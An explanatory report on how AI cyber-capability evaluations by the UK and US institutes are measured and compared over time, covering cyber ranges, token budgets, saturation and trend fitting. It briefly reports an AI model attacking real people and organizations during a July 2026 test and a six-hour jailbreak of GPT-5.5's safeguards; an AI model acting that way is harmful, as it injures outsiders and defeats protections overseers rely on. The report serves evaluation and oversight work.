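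On MLAgentBench, by contrast, Sonnet fell from 57% to 49% and the June Sonnet from 46% to 30%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 23%. (The November summary gives 48% as the best reference score, but the highest in the detailed results is the June Sonnet's 46%.) Between the two tests, the US institute had raised the number of attempts from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100, and had capped the tools' running time at two hours. It also appears to have dropped a task. The December report lists nine tasks, but its average leaves out one on house prices. Removing that task from the November results would have raised Sonnet's score slightly, to 58%, so the omission does not explain the fall.

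OpenAI's o1 and Sonnet scored one point apart in the December test, where both were tested under the same conditions. Comparing only the headline numbers, 57% for Sonnet in November and 48% for o1 in December, would make o1 look well behind.

The o1 report also contradicts itself on o1's score for the apprentice tasks, giving 46% in its summary and 36% in the detailed results. With 13 tasks, 36% is impossible, because four successes make 31% and five make 38%. The table uses 46% because that score is at least possible (six of 13).

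### What a second evaluator adds

A second evaluator can catch mistakes that belong to the first, such as a broken Python tool. To see which mistakes it can catch, split the shortfall between a model's real ability $A$ and its recorded score into a part $c$ that both evaluators share and a part $e$ that is peculiar to each of them:

$$S_1=A-c-e_1,\qquad S_2=A-c-e_2,\qquad S_1-S_2=e_2-e_1$$

If the US and UK institutes run the same test, any difference between their results, beyond chance, comes from errors specific to each institute. Errors they share affect both results equally, so agreement can't reveal them. In 2024 the institutes used the same early version of each model and the same basic loop. The US institute also ran its cyber and machine-learning tests on Inspect, testing software that the UK institute had made public that April, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

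The joint tests of 2024 used different tasks at each institute, so they were not a check of this kind. Their results on o1 also differed. In the US cyber tests, o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, and three more. In the British ones, it was behind Sonnet at the easier level and no better at the next. The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of this difference, since all three of o1's extra successes were in cryptography, which makes up a good part of Cybench. The tool problems may have mattered too. On a family of British tasks with deliberately faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and o1-preview 73%. An official who read only one institute's results could have reached a different conclusion about whether o1 was a step up in hacking skill than one who read only the other's.

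Evaluators can check each other's errors only by running the same tests. US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's AISI tried this in October and November 2024. Each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same three benchmarks, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. At least two of the benchmarks were so easy for current models that the scores gave little information about them. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a joint test, not to discover something new about Llama.

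A larger group tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools, in a joint exercise published in July 2025. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union and others took part, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

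UK AISI reported that agents behaved safely slightly more often in English, at about 40% of tests overall, but this did not hold for every model or scenario, and English sometimes did worse. The highest rate for any model in any language was about 57%. The institute called the findings indicative because the set of tests was small. It also concluded that human reviewers need to record more than pass or fail, to separate safety problems from ability problems. Otherwise, an agent that lacks the skill to carry out a fraud could pass alongside one that refuses to try. As agents improve, fewer will pass for lack of skill, so a long series of pass rates would make safety appear to worsen when only skill had changed.

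The most recent joint test was of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July and updated on 12 August, found it well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model on cyber tasks. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks on turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average.

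Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two bodies could run only some of their cyber tests. They switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. Unlike in 2024, the two bodies published a single set of figures and did not say which of them ran each test, so outsiders cannot tell whether one repeated the other's runs or whether their results agreed.

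### Ten attempts at "The Last Ones"

Kimi K3 also attempted "The Last Ones", the best-known test in the recent British series. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a long attack. The model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and needs 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so success shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended company.

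The UK's AI Security Institute usually gives each model ten attempts. In May 2026 it reported that the first version of Claude Mythos Preview it tested solved the range in three of ten attempts, and a later checkpoint solved it in six. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten, the lower end is the rate $p$ at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

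$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025$$

Solving this gives $p\approx0.07$. The upper end, about 0.65, is the rate at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. So the first checkpoint's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The same calculation for the second checkpoint's six successes gives a range of 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, which is nearly two-thirds of each.

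Two intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so it is better to compare the checkpoints directly. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in twenty attempts at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. These results therefore don't rule out that the newer checkpoint was no better.

Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was better. It was also the first model to solve a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an attack on an industrial control system. Counting steps helps too, because a count of full solutions doesn't distinguish an attempt that stalls at step 31 from one that stalls at step 2. The table shows both full solutions and steps, with intervals calculated as above.

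| Model | Reported | Solved | 95% interval | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | — |
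| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% | 17 |

Kimi K3's number of full solutions is compatible with GPT-5.5's, but it completed about five fewer steps than GPT-5.5 had in April. By July, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them solved the range in six or seven attempts out of ten.

More attempts would narrow the intervals. To have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one, an evaluator needs about 40 attempts with each model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400. During a few days of pre-release access, time may be a harder constraint than money. Because every attempt is on the same network, "The Last Ones", more attempts would still not show how a model would do on a network with a different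 layout.

### One name, several models

GPT-5.5 appears twice in the table. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) relayed the institute's figure of two successes in ten at the end of April, and The Decoder's article gives the same number. About two weeks later, the institute's own post gave three in ten. In that post, the institute attributes the change in Mythos Preview's figure to the newer checkpoint but does not explain the change in GPT-5.5's.

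The institute may have run a fresh batch of ten attempts on the same model. If GPT-5.5's true success rate was 25%, a batch of ten would produce two successes 28% of the time and three successes 25% of the time, so chance could easily explain a difference of one. OpenAI might also have supplied a different version, or the institute might have changed its scaffold or corrected a score. The two batches shouldn't be combined if the model or the setup changed. If they were separate runs of the same model, they should be combined, which gives five successes in twenty and a narrower interval of 9% to 49%.

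Something similar happened on the expert-level tasks. The institute's first report on Mythos Preview gave the model's success rate as 73%. Its comparison with GPT-5.5 a few weeks later gave 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The gap is within the margin of error either way, but Anthropic's model is ahead of OpenAI's with the first figure and behind it with the second.

A model's name therefore does not identify which checkpoint the testers used. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint to its partners, so a company that read the April results might have been using a noticeably stronger model by May. A dated identifier for each checkpoint, like those in the 2024 reports, would show which checkpoint each score belongs to.

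A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model, so even a dated checkpoint does not specify which safeguards were in place. UK testers needed six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the testers had a configuration problem, so they could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

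## Keeping the test the same as models improve

The simplest way to test a new generation of models is to keep the tasks, scaffold and token budget used for the last one. Scores taken a year apart are then comparable, but the newer model may be able to do much more than its score suggests, because the test conditions suited an older model. Alternatively, the evaluator can try to get the best performance from each model, using a larger budget and better software every time. Each score is then closer to the model's real ability, but part of the difference between two scores comes from the evaluator's extra effort.

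The UK's AI Security Institute does some of each. For its "narrow" cyber suite, which has self-contained tasks in skills such as taking apart compiled software and breaking into web applications, it uses a simple scaffold and a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. On its cyber ranges, the limit is 100 million tokens.

### What the token limit is for

Evaluators limit tokens partly to save money and partly because a score would otherwise depend on how long someone was willing to let the model run. As UK AISI points out, a limit only works if a larger budget would not change the result much. Until recently that was a fair assumption, because older models stopped making progress early. They lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches, so extra tokens mostly just raised the cost.

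The limit's second purpose, which has become more important as models have improved, is to keep the newest models measurable. The AI Security Institute uses the narrow suite to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability (here 80%). Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

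The token limit can hide a model's skill, as it did with GPT-5.5. Six tasks in the suite would take a human expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the limit. When the institute removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, tested models at a range of token budgets. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the narrow suite only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. On public tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model leveled off within its usual budget. The researchers think extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see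 whether it crashes.

They also compared the number of tokens each task required with the time it would take a skilled person. If $h$ is the human time, the tokens needed grow roughly as

$$T \propto h^{\alpha},\qquad 0.7\lesssim\alpha\lesssim1.0$$

so a task twice as long needs somewhere between 60% and 100% more tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the ones people worry about most. "The Last Ones", at about 20 expert hours, is the extreme case. No model completed it on less than 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million limit every model would have failed to finish it, and a chart of full solutions would show a flat line at zero through all the progress of 2026. (The rule is loose, though. Claude Mythos Preview finished all six of the longest tasks in the narrow suite within 2.5 million tokens, and the researchers expect the requirement to fall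 as models become more economical.)

The scaffold has to stay fixed for the same reason, and changing it can effectively change the token limit. The better scaffold from the institute's earlier experiment used tokens so efficiently that switching to it under the published limit of 2.5 million tokens would be equivalent to raising the limit to about 19 million. The institute's first published tests already mixed scaffolds. AISI (2024) gave models a plain set of tools for most hacking challenges and a special scaffold with dedicated software for the harder ones. That was reasonable for finding out what the models could do, but it means the gap between the easy and hard scores partly reflects the tools.

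### A fixed limit does not give a fixed error

Keeping the token limit fixed does not ensure that scores understate ability by the same amount in each generation of models. The institute found that the shortfall grew under a fixed limit, so it does not cancel out of the trend.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. The institute estimated how fast the best time horizon was growing for models released over the previous year, with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. The trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. While the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubles twice, growing fourfold, the horizon at 50 million doubles 3.2 times, growing about ninefold ($2^{3.2}\approx9.2$). Both series are internally consistent, but an official who saw only the first would think AI was improving much more slowly than one who saw only the second.

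AISI estimated that the strongest models at the time of the study had a horizon of roughly 2 hours at the smaller budget and 14 hours at the larger one. The 14-hour estimate is somewhat doubtful because the longest task in the narrow suite takes 12 hours, so the estimate relies on extending a fitted curve past the last task. The evaluator has to choose between a fairly solid estimate at a small budget and a shaky one at a realistic budget.

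A realistic token budget depends on what an attacker would spend, which changes as tokens get cheaper. Even 50 million tokens may not be enough. The study mentions a separate test by the research group Epoch AI, in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch and got further than any earlier model.

The institute now tests the strongest models at several token budgets and reports a curve instead of a single score, so the result for model $m$ becomes a function $S(m,b)$ of the budget $b$. This would largely resolve the conflict if the institute always includes the old budget among the new ones. The point at 2.5 million tokens continues the old series, and the points at larger budgets show how much the old series misses. The drawback is cost, since long runs are expensive and the evaluator needs many of them. The institute is trying to predict the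 results of long runs from short ones, and it has released a tool that stops testing a task once the estimate is precise enough.

### When models run out of test

Saturation happens when models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them. It differs from the token limit problem because a larger token budget makes it worse.

A model's success rate normally falls as tasks get longer, and its 80% time horizon is the task length at which the rate drops to 80%. No time horizon can be calculated for a saturated test because the model solves even the longest tasks every time, so the rate never drops and the horizon could be 13 hours or 300. Claude Mythos Preview reached this point on the narrow suite in the spring of 2026, even with the token limit on. The institute could still give it a time horizon, but with a very wide margin of error at the upper end.

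When a test saturates, a chart of the best score so far goes flat at the top, which looks like a plateau even though progress may be at its fastest. This is a problem for using a baseline to guard against gradual acceptance, since every new release gets the same unremarkable 100% on a test that once alarmed people. A saturated test can still show when weaker models catch up, which matters for models that anyone can download.

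The institute has been replacing saturated tests since 2024. Its first cyber tests included public challenges written for high-school students, and the best models of the time solved more than half of them. By early 2025 it was moving to its own simulated networks. In a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem of the institute explained that it was doing so because the public challenges were unrealistic, too simple, and did not represent defenders watching the network.

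The public tests used by other evaluators also become too easy. Kimi K3 scored 32% on one of them, ExploitBench, in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 100%. ExploitBench has since been rebuilt with software flaws found in the previous three months, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39% on that version.

Both numbers are correct, but the drop from 100% to 39% has at least two possible explanations. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, or descriptions of the old ones may have appeared in the model's training data, in which case the 100% was partly memorization. Running a few older models on both versions would help distinguish these explanations, because a model trained before the old flaws became public could not have memorized them. If an evaluator replaces one version with the other without such a comparison, scores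 from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

### Zero Energy

AI models have already solved AISI's most ambitious replacement test, a cyber range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run.

The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike "The Last Ones", where the designers left a weak route for an attacker to find, this range has no deliberate weak route and follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. The network has separate login systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, a dedicated computer for administrators,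 and automatic protection on individual machines. The model starts on an attacker's computer that can reach the network but has no login details, and it has to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator account (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The institute gives the model only that objective.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
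|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in the institute's infrastructure. Many headlines gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, but that was its fastest run, so the medians are better for a long-term record. The fastest run cost an estimated $50.

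GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at a cost of about $2.30 per million. At that price, the 2.5 million tokens the narrow suite allows per task would cost less than six dollars. An attacker who wanted a company's research could afford to spend more.

The institute reported that the two Astra models went beyond applying known techniques: they formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. It also described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human steering the model might improve them.

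#### How long the test lasted

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's head, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sky News that nobody had expected a model to solve it until the following year (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*).

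A test that every strong model passes and every weaker model fails ranks the models but doesn't show how far apart they are. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never completed the range, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, always did. The real gap may be smaller than this suggests, since the institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The institute has so far tested only OpenAI's models on the range, so there is no like-for-like comparison with other companies' models.

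Evaluators can still track progress after the success rate reaches 100% by recording time and cost. Both Astra models solved the range every time, but the newer one took a little over a third as long and cost about 40% as much. These measures remain useful until the figures become too small to matter.

#### The misconfigured router

The models were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and then work their way into its internal systems. But a mistake in the router's settings let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, and so contact protected servers directly from the attacker's computer. They still had no login details. The institute now describes the test as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold.

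The flaw matters more for the series than for the ranking. It made the test easier than its designers intended, so the result doesn't show that the models broke in from outside. The test was also easier because the institute had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, the machines lacked security updates issued since September 2026, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms.

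According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This is a better design, but the new scores won't be directly comparable with the old ones. If a model released in 2027 solves the outside version half the time, it will score below the 100% of November 2026 but may still be the stronger attacker. The institute can tell only if it also runs GPT-6.2 Astra on the new version.

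The institute says Zero Energy is significantly harder than "The Last Ones" but can't say precisely how much harder. One test shows improvement since April and the other shows further improvement by the autumn, but there is no common scale for comparing the two gains.

### A change the institute did not choose

Evaluators usually change a test because it has become too easy for models, but in 2026 the UK institute had to change its tests because they had become unsafe to run. In July, a model attacked real people and organizations during a cyber test with open internet access. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them.

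AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests in real time, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI could then resume most of its testing. When it ran Zero Energy in November, the models had no internet access.

Whether results from before and after the pause are comparable depends on how much a test relied on the internet. The institute had provided access because real attackers have it. Removing it may make no difference on a self-contained puzzle, but in a long attack, a model that can look up documentation or download tools has an advantage over one that can't. Real-time monitoring could also affect results, since staff may stop a suspicious run that was about to succeed.

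Most of these changes make a test harder for the model, so if a new model scores higher than an old one despite having lost the internet, the improvement is probably real and may be larger than it looks. If it scores lower, the score alone can't show whether the model is weaker or the stricter conditions held it back. The success on Zero Energy is probably a real improvement, since the two Astra models solved a harder network without the internet. However, the router mistake biases this comparison in the other direction, so the improvement could also be smaller than it looks.

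The rule fails when the evaluator has also redesigned the tasks, because the new tasks can be unintentionally easier. It also doesn't apply to tests of misbehavior. A model without internet access has fewer ways to attack outsiders, so a lower count of such attacks after October would be weak evidence that models had become better behaved.

The pause also covered most of September, when the institute already lacked results for several new models. Its later results for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy filled part of the gap.

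### The reading scores of 1986

Changes to the testers' routers and budgets could hide even a large change in ability. The best-known warning about this comes from American schools.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government survey of what schoolchildren know. It has run since 1969, mainly to show change over time. In 1986 the average reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to fall sharply from 1984. The drop was too large to be believable over two years, and nothing obvious had happened in schools to cause it.

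The Educational Testing Service, which ran the survey, had kept many of the same reading questions but put them in booklets with different subjects. It had also changed the order of some questions, the timing, and the way students marked their answers. None of these changes looked important to the testers when they made them.

In 1988 the testers ran an experiment to find out whether the changes had caused the drop in scores. They gave one random group of students the 1984 version of the test and another the 1986 version. Since the groups were equivalent and took the tests in the same year, any difference between them had to come from the tests. The students who took the 1986 version did worse, by enough to account for much of the supposed decline. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who published the investigation in 1990, could not attribute the effect to any single change. Their advice, "When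 measuring change, do not change the measure," has since become a motto among test designers.

Evaluators have made substantial changes to their tests between generations of AI models. When the US institute changed its procedure in late 2024, for example, the upgraded Sonnet's score on MLAgentBench fell by eight points. Faults in a test can also appear or disappear unnoticed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts of models at work and found refusals and faulty tool use among them. If such faults affect 10% of runs in one generation and 2% in the next, scores will rise even if the models are equally capable.

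In one respect, evaluators of AI have a harder job than the NAEP testers had. A fall in reading scores was suspicious because children's reading does not change that fast. AI ability does, so evaluators cannot reject a surprising jump simply because it is large.

### Connecting an old test to a new one

Beaton and Zwick's advice not to change the measure when measuring change is not enough for AI, because a test that never changes eventually stops measuring anything. The remedies all involve some overlap between the old test and the new one.

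The easiest way to keep scores comparable is to carry some tasks, called anchor tasks, over from one version of the test to the next. Suppose (all figures invented) that an old model solved 60% of the old test and 60% of its ten anchor tasks. The evaluator then replaces the other tasks with harder ones, and a new model solves 50% of the new test but 90% of the anchors. The overall score has dropped by ten points because the new tasks are harder, even though the new model scores thirty points higher on the tasks both models attempted.

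Anchor tasks must be secret, or models may learn the answers in training. They must be neither too easy nor too hard for either generation of models, which rules out the six longest tasks in the institute's narrow suite, since Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The evaluator must present the tasks in the same way each time, with the same budget and scaffold, because in 1986 identical questions gave different results when their surroundings changed. There must also be enough anchor tasks. AISI has found that newer models do worse than the ones they replaced on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a small set of anchors could by chance show a decline that the full set would not.

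Since anchors wear out, an evaluator needs a chain of them, with one set connecting the first version of the test to the second, another connecting the second to the third, and so on. Each link adds some error. If every link has a standard error of five points and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has a standard error of $5\sqrt{4}=10$ points. A long series may therefore be reliable from one year to the next but much less reliable from end to end, which is the comparison a baseline is meant to support.

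The second remedy is to run the old and new tests side by side for a while. Since the 1986 trouble, NAEP has kept the procedures of its long-term trend test as steady as possible while updating a separate main test as school subjects change. When it revised the trend test in 2004, it gave the old and new versions in the same year to measure the difference. The UK institute could do the same by continuing to report results for the narrow suite at 2.5 million tokens and "The Last Ones" alongside those for Zero Energy and its successors, even when the old results are no longer interesting.

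The third remedy is to rerun old models on the new test. Here evaluators of AI have an advantage over NAEP. The testers in 1988 needed two random groups because a child who has taken one version of a test will remember it during the other. A model can take both, as often as the evaluator likes, and remember neither. If $R$ is an old reference model that has taken both tests, and $N$ is a new model that has taken only the new one, the evaluator can estimate how $N$ would have scored on the old test:

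$$\hat S_{\text{old}}(N)=S_{\text{new}}(N)+\big[S_{\text{old}}(R)-S_{\text{new}}(R)\big]$$

The term in brackets corrects for the change of test. The formula assumes that the change affects both models equally, which is often wrong, and the institute's token study shows roughly how wrong. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so their correction is a ratio instead of a difference. One recent model's horizon went from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million, a ratio of six. Applying that ratio to the strongest models' 2 hours at the smaller budget predicts 12 hours at the larger one. The institute's own estimate is about 14, so the correction works tolerably well.

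The correction works much less well with an older reference model. Because the trend is 60% steeper at the larger budget, the ratio between the two horizons keeps growing. It is now about seven, and would have been about three when the horizon at 2.5 million tokens was a quarter of its present length. An evaluator who used a reference model from that time would predict a horizon of 6 hours for the strongest models, less than half of the institute's estimate. The reference model should therefore be as recent as possible, and ideally the evaluator should use several from different generations to see whether the correction is changing.

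All of this takes evaluators' time away from the newest model, usually during the few days when they have early access to it, and requires continued access to old models. The institute ran two older OpenAI models on Zero Energy along with the new one. Without them, twelve successes out of twelve might just have meant that the range was easy. The same three models would be the natural ones to run on the range's next version.

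## Calculating a trend from repeated tests

Anchor tasks and reference models let an evaluator compare one generation of models with the next. To describe many generations at once, the evaluator has to turn a list of scores into a rate, such as "doubling every eight months", or a distance, such as "eight months behind". The UK institute does this mainly with time horizons, which measure models against the working time of human experts. The US center uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together.

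### From task lengths to a doubling time

The UK institute took its time-horizon method from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The institute first estimates how long a human expert would take on each task in the narrow cyber suite. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

The next step is to fit a curve that predicts each model's success from the length of a task. The curve is logistic, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is easiest to write in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If $h$ is the expert's time and $p(h)$ the model's chance of success,

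$$\frac{p(h)}{1-p(h)}=\left(\frac{h_{50}}{h}\right)^{b}$$

Here $h_{50}$ is the length of task that the model completes half the time, and $b$ sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. Setting the odds to 4 gives the 80% time horizon:

$$h_{80}=\frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/b}}$$

The AI Security Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in the suite, with 2.5 million tokens per task. If $b$ were 1 (an invented value), each doubling of task length would halve the odds of success. The model would then complete 64-minute tasks half the time and tasks of just over four hours one time in five. A time horizon is therefore hard to interpret without its success rate. The institute's trends report used 50%, and its later work focuses on 80%. In November 2025 it found the same doubling time for both, which suggests that $b$ had stayed about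 the same as models improved.

The last step is to take the best model at each date and fit an exponential curve through their horizons:

$$H(t)=H_0\cdot 2^{t/T}$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start and $T$ is the doubling time. In November 2025 the institute estimated $T$ at 8 months, and in February 2026 at 4.7 months.

Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives a horizon of $16\times2^{12/8}\approx45$ minutes after a year, and a doubling time of 4.7 months gives $16\times2^{12/4.7}\approx94$ minutes. After two years, the horizons are about two hours and nine hours, respectively. Sonnet 4.5 was below the frontier on cyber tasks, so these figures illustrate the calculation and are not a forecast for the best models. The institute also warns that the curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

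### From 8 months to 4.7

Three months is a short time for the estimated pace to change that much, and some of the difference may come from how the institute calculated the two figures. The trends report, published the month after the November estimate, covers models from early 2023, when they could manage cyber tasks of less than ten minutes, to mid-2025, when they could manage tasks of over an hour. The 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress sped up then, the longer series averaged a slower period with a faster one.

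The task lengths changed too. The AI Security Institute used experts' estimates of how long each task would take for the time horizons in the trends report, but by May 2026 it had timed people doing more than a third of the tasks in the suite.

Plotting later checkpoints of some pre-2025 models at the models' original release dates may also have lengthened the older estimate of the doubling time. Suppose (all figures invented) that a company released a model in January 2024, and the institute tested a July 2024 checkpoint of it that had a horizon of 10 minutes. A model released in July 2025 reaches 60 minutes. If the first point is plotted at January 2024, the sixfold rise takes 18 months and the doubling time is 7 months. If it is plotted at July 2024, the rise takes 12 months and the doubling time is 4.6 months. The trend that starts in late 2024 includes few of these misdated models. The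 institute described its 8-month estimate as an upper bound.

The acceleration may be real despite these changes, because METR's separate data on software tasks points the same way. METR's original task set showed the horizon doubling about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. Using METR's results, the UK institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Because METR uses different tasks, the agreement makes it less likely that the British result comes from an odd choice of cyber problems. But the two organizations use the same basic method and test many of the same models, so they could share other errors. METR also revised its task set in January 2026, and it could not directly compare growth rates on the two versions over the whole period because it had not retested the pre-2023 models (METR, 2026).

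### How sensitive the estimate is

The UK institute checked its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time by recalculating it with one model left out at a time. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, a 16-minute horizon would grow to between about 84 and 122 minutes in one year and to roughly 7 to 15 hours in two, so a modest uncertainty in the rate becomes a large one in the forecast. The check covers only the influence of single models, so it would not reveal a problem with the tasks, which are the same for every model.

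The institute measured the uncertainty of each horizon by redrawing its tasks and attempts at random 1,000 times and looking at how much the result varied. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the long end of the curve depends on a few problems that might be unusually easy or hard for AI. METR has 31 tasks of that length but had timed people on only five of them. METR also found its trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. After METR's revision, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, a range METR still called very wide.

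Errors in the human times have a less obvious effect. If experts overestimated every task by the same proportion, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would be unaffected. A problem arises if they overestimated long tasks more than short ones. Suppose that a task listed at 10 minutes really takes 10 minutes, while one listed at 12 hours really takes about 5. If real time grows as the listed time to the power 0.8, which fits those two points, the doubling time becomes

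$$\frac{4.7}{0.8}\approx5.9\text{ months}$$

That is slower than the institute's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, but still faster than 8 months. The institute has few human timings for its six longest tasks, so it can't rule out an error of this kind.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out well above both trend lines, although saturation makes their exact time horizons uncertain. The two models appeared at almost the same time, so they can't show a new slope. The institute says it is unclear whether they mark a faster trend or an isolated jump. Mythos Preview made less difference on METR's software tasks, where including it shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.

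### Scoring models and tasks together

Time horizons need someone to estimate how long each task takes a person. Item response theory does without this by working out the difficulty of a task from which models solve it. Testing organizations developed the method for students and exam questions. The US center uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the model's chance of solving the task is

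$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The center starts with a table of which models solved which tasks and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It estimates both together because solving hard tasks raises a model's estimated ability, and failures by strong models raise a task's estimated difficulty.

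The center then converts abilities to points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. With $R_i$ for the model's points and $D_j$ for the task's,

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=10^{(R_i-D_j)/400}$$

so 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, and 200 points multiply them by about three. A model that solves a task 50% of the time has odds of 1 to 1. With 200 more points it has odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and with another 200 it has odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The same gain in ability adds 25 percentage points the first time and only 15 the second. A plain percentage therefore makes progress appear to slow as a model nears the top of a test, and the points scale corrects for this.

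The method also works when the tests keep changing, because models do not all have to take the same ones. The center's spring 2026 calculation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Results on older tests, such as Cybench, stay in the calculation and connect old models to new ones, much as anchor tasks do.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every model and every task leaves all the predictions the same, so only differences between scores from the same calculation are meaningful. When the center refits the scale with new models and tests, an old model's score can change even though nobody has retested it. Anyone using the scores as a long-term baseline should compare the whole set of models from one calculation, or ask the center to hold one old model's score fixed.

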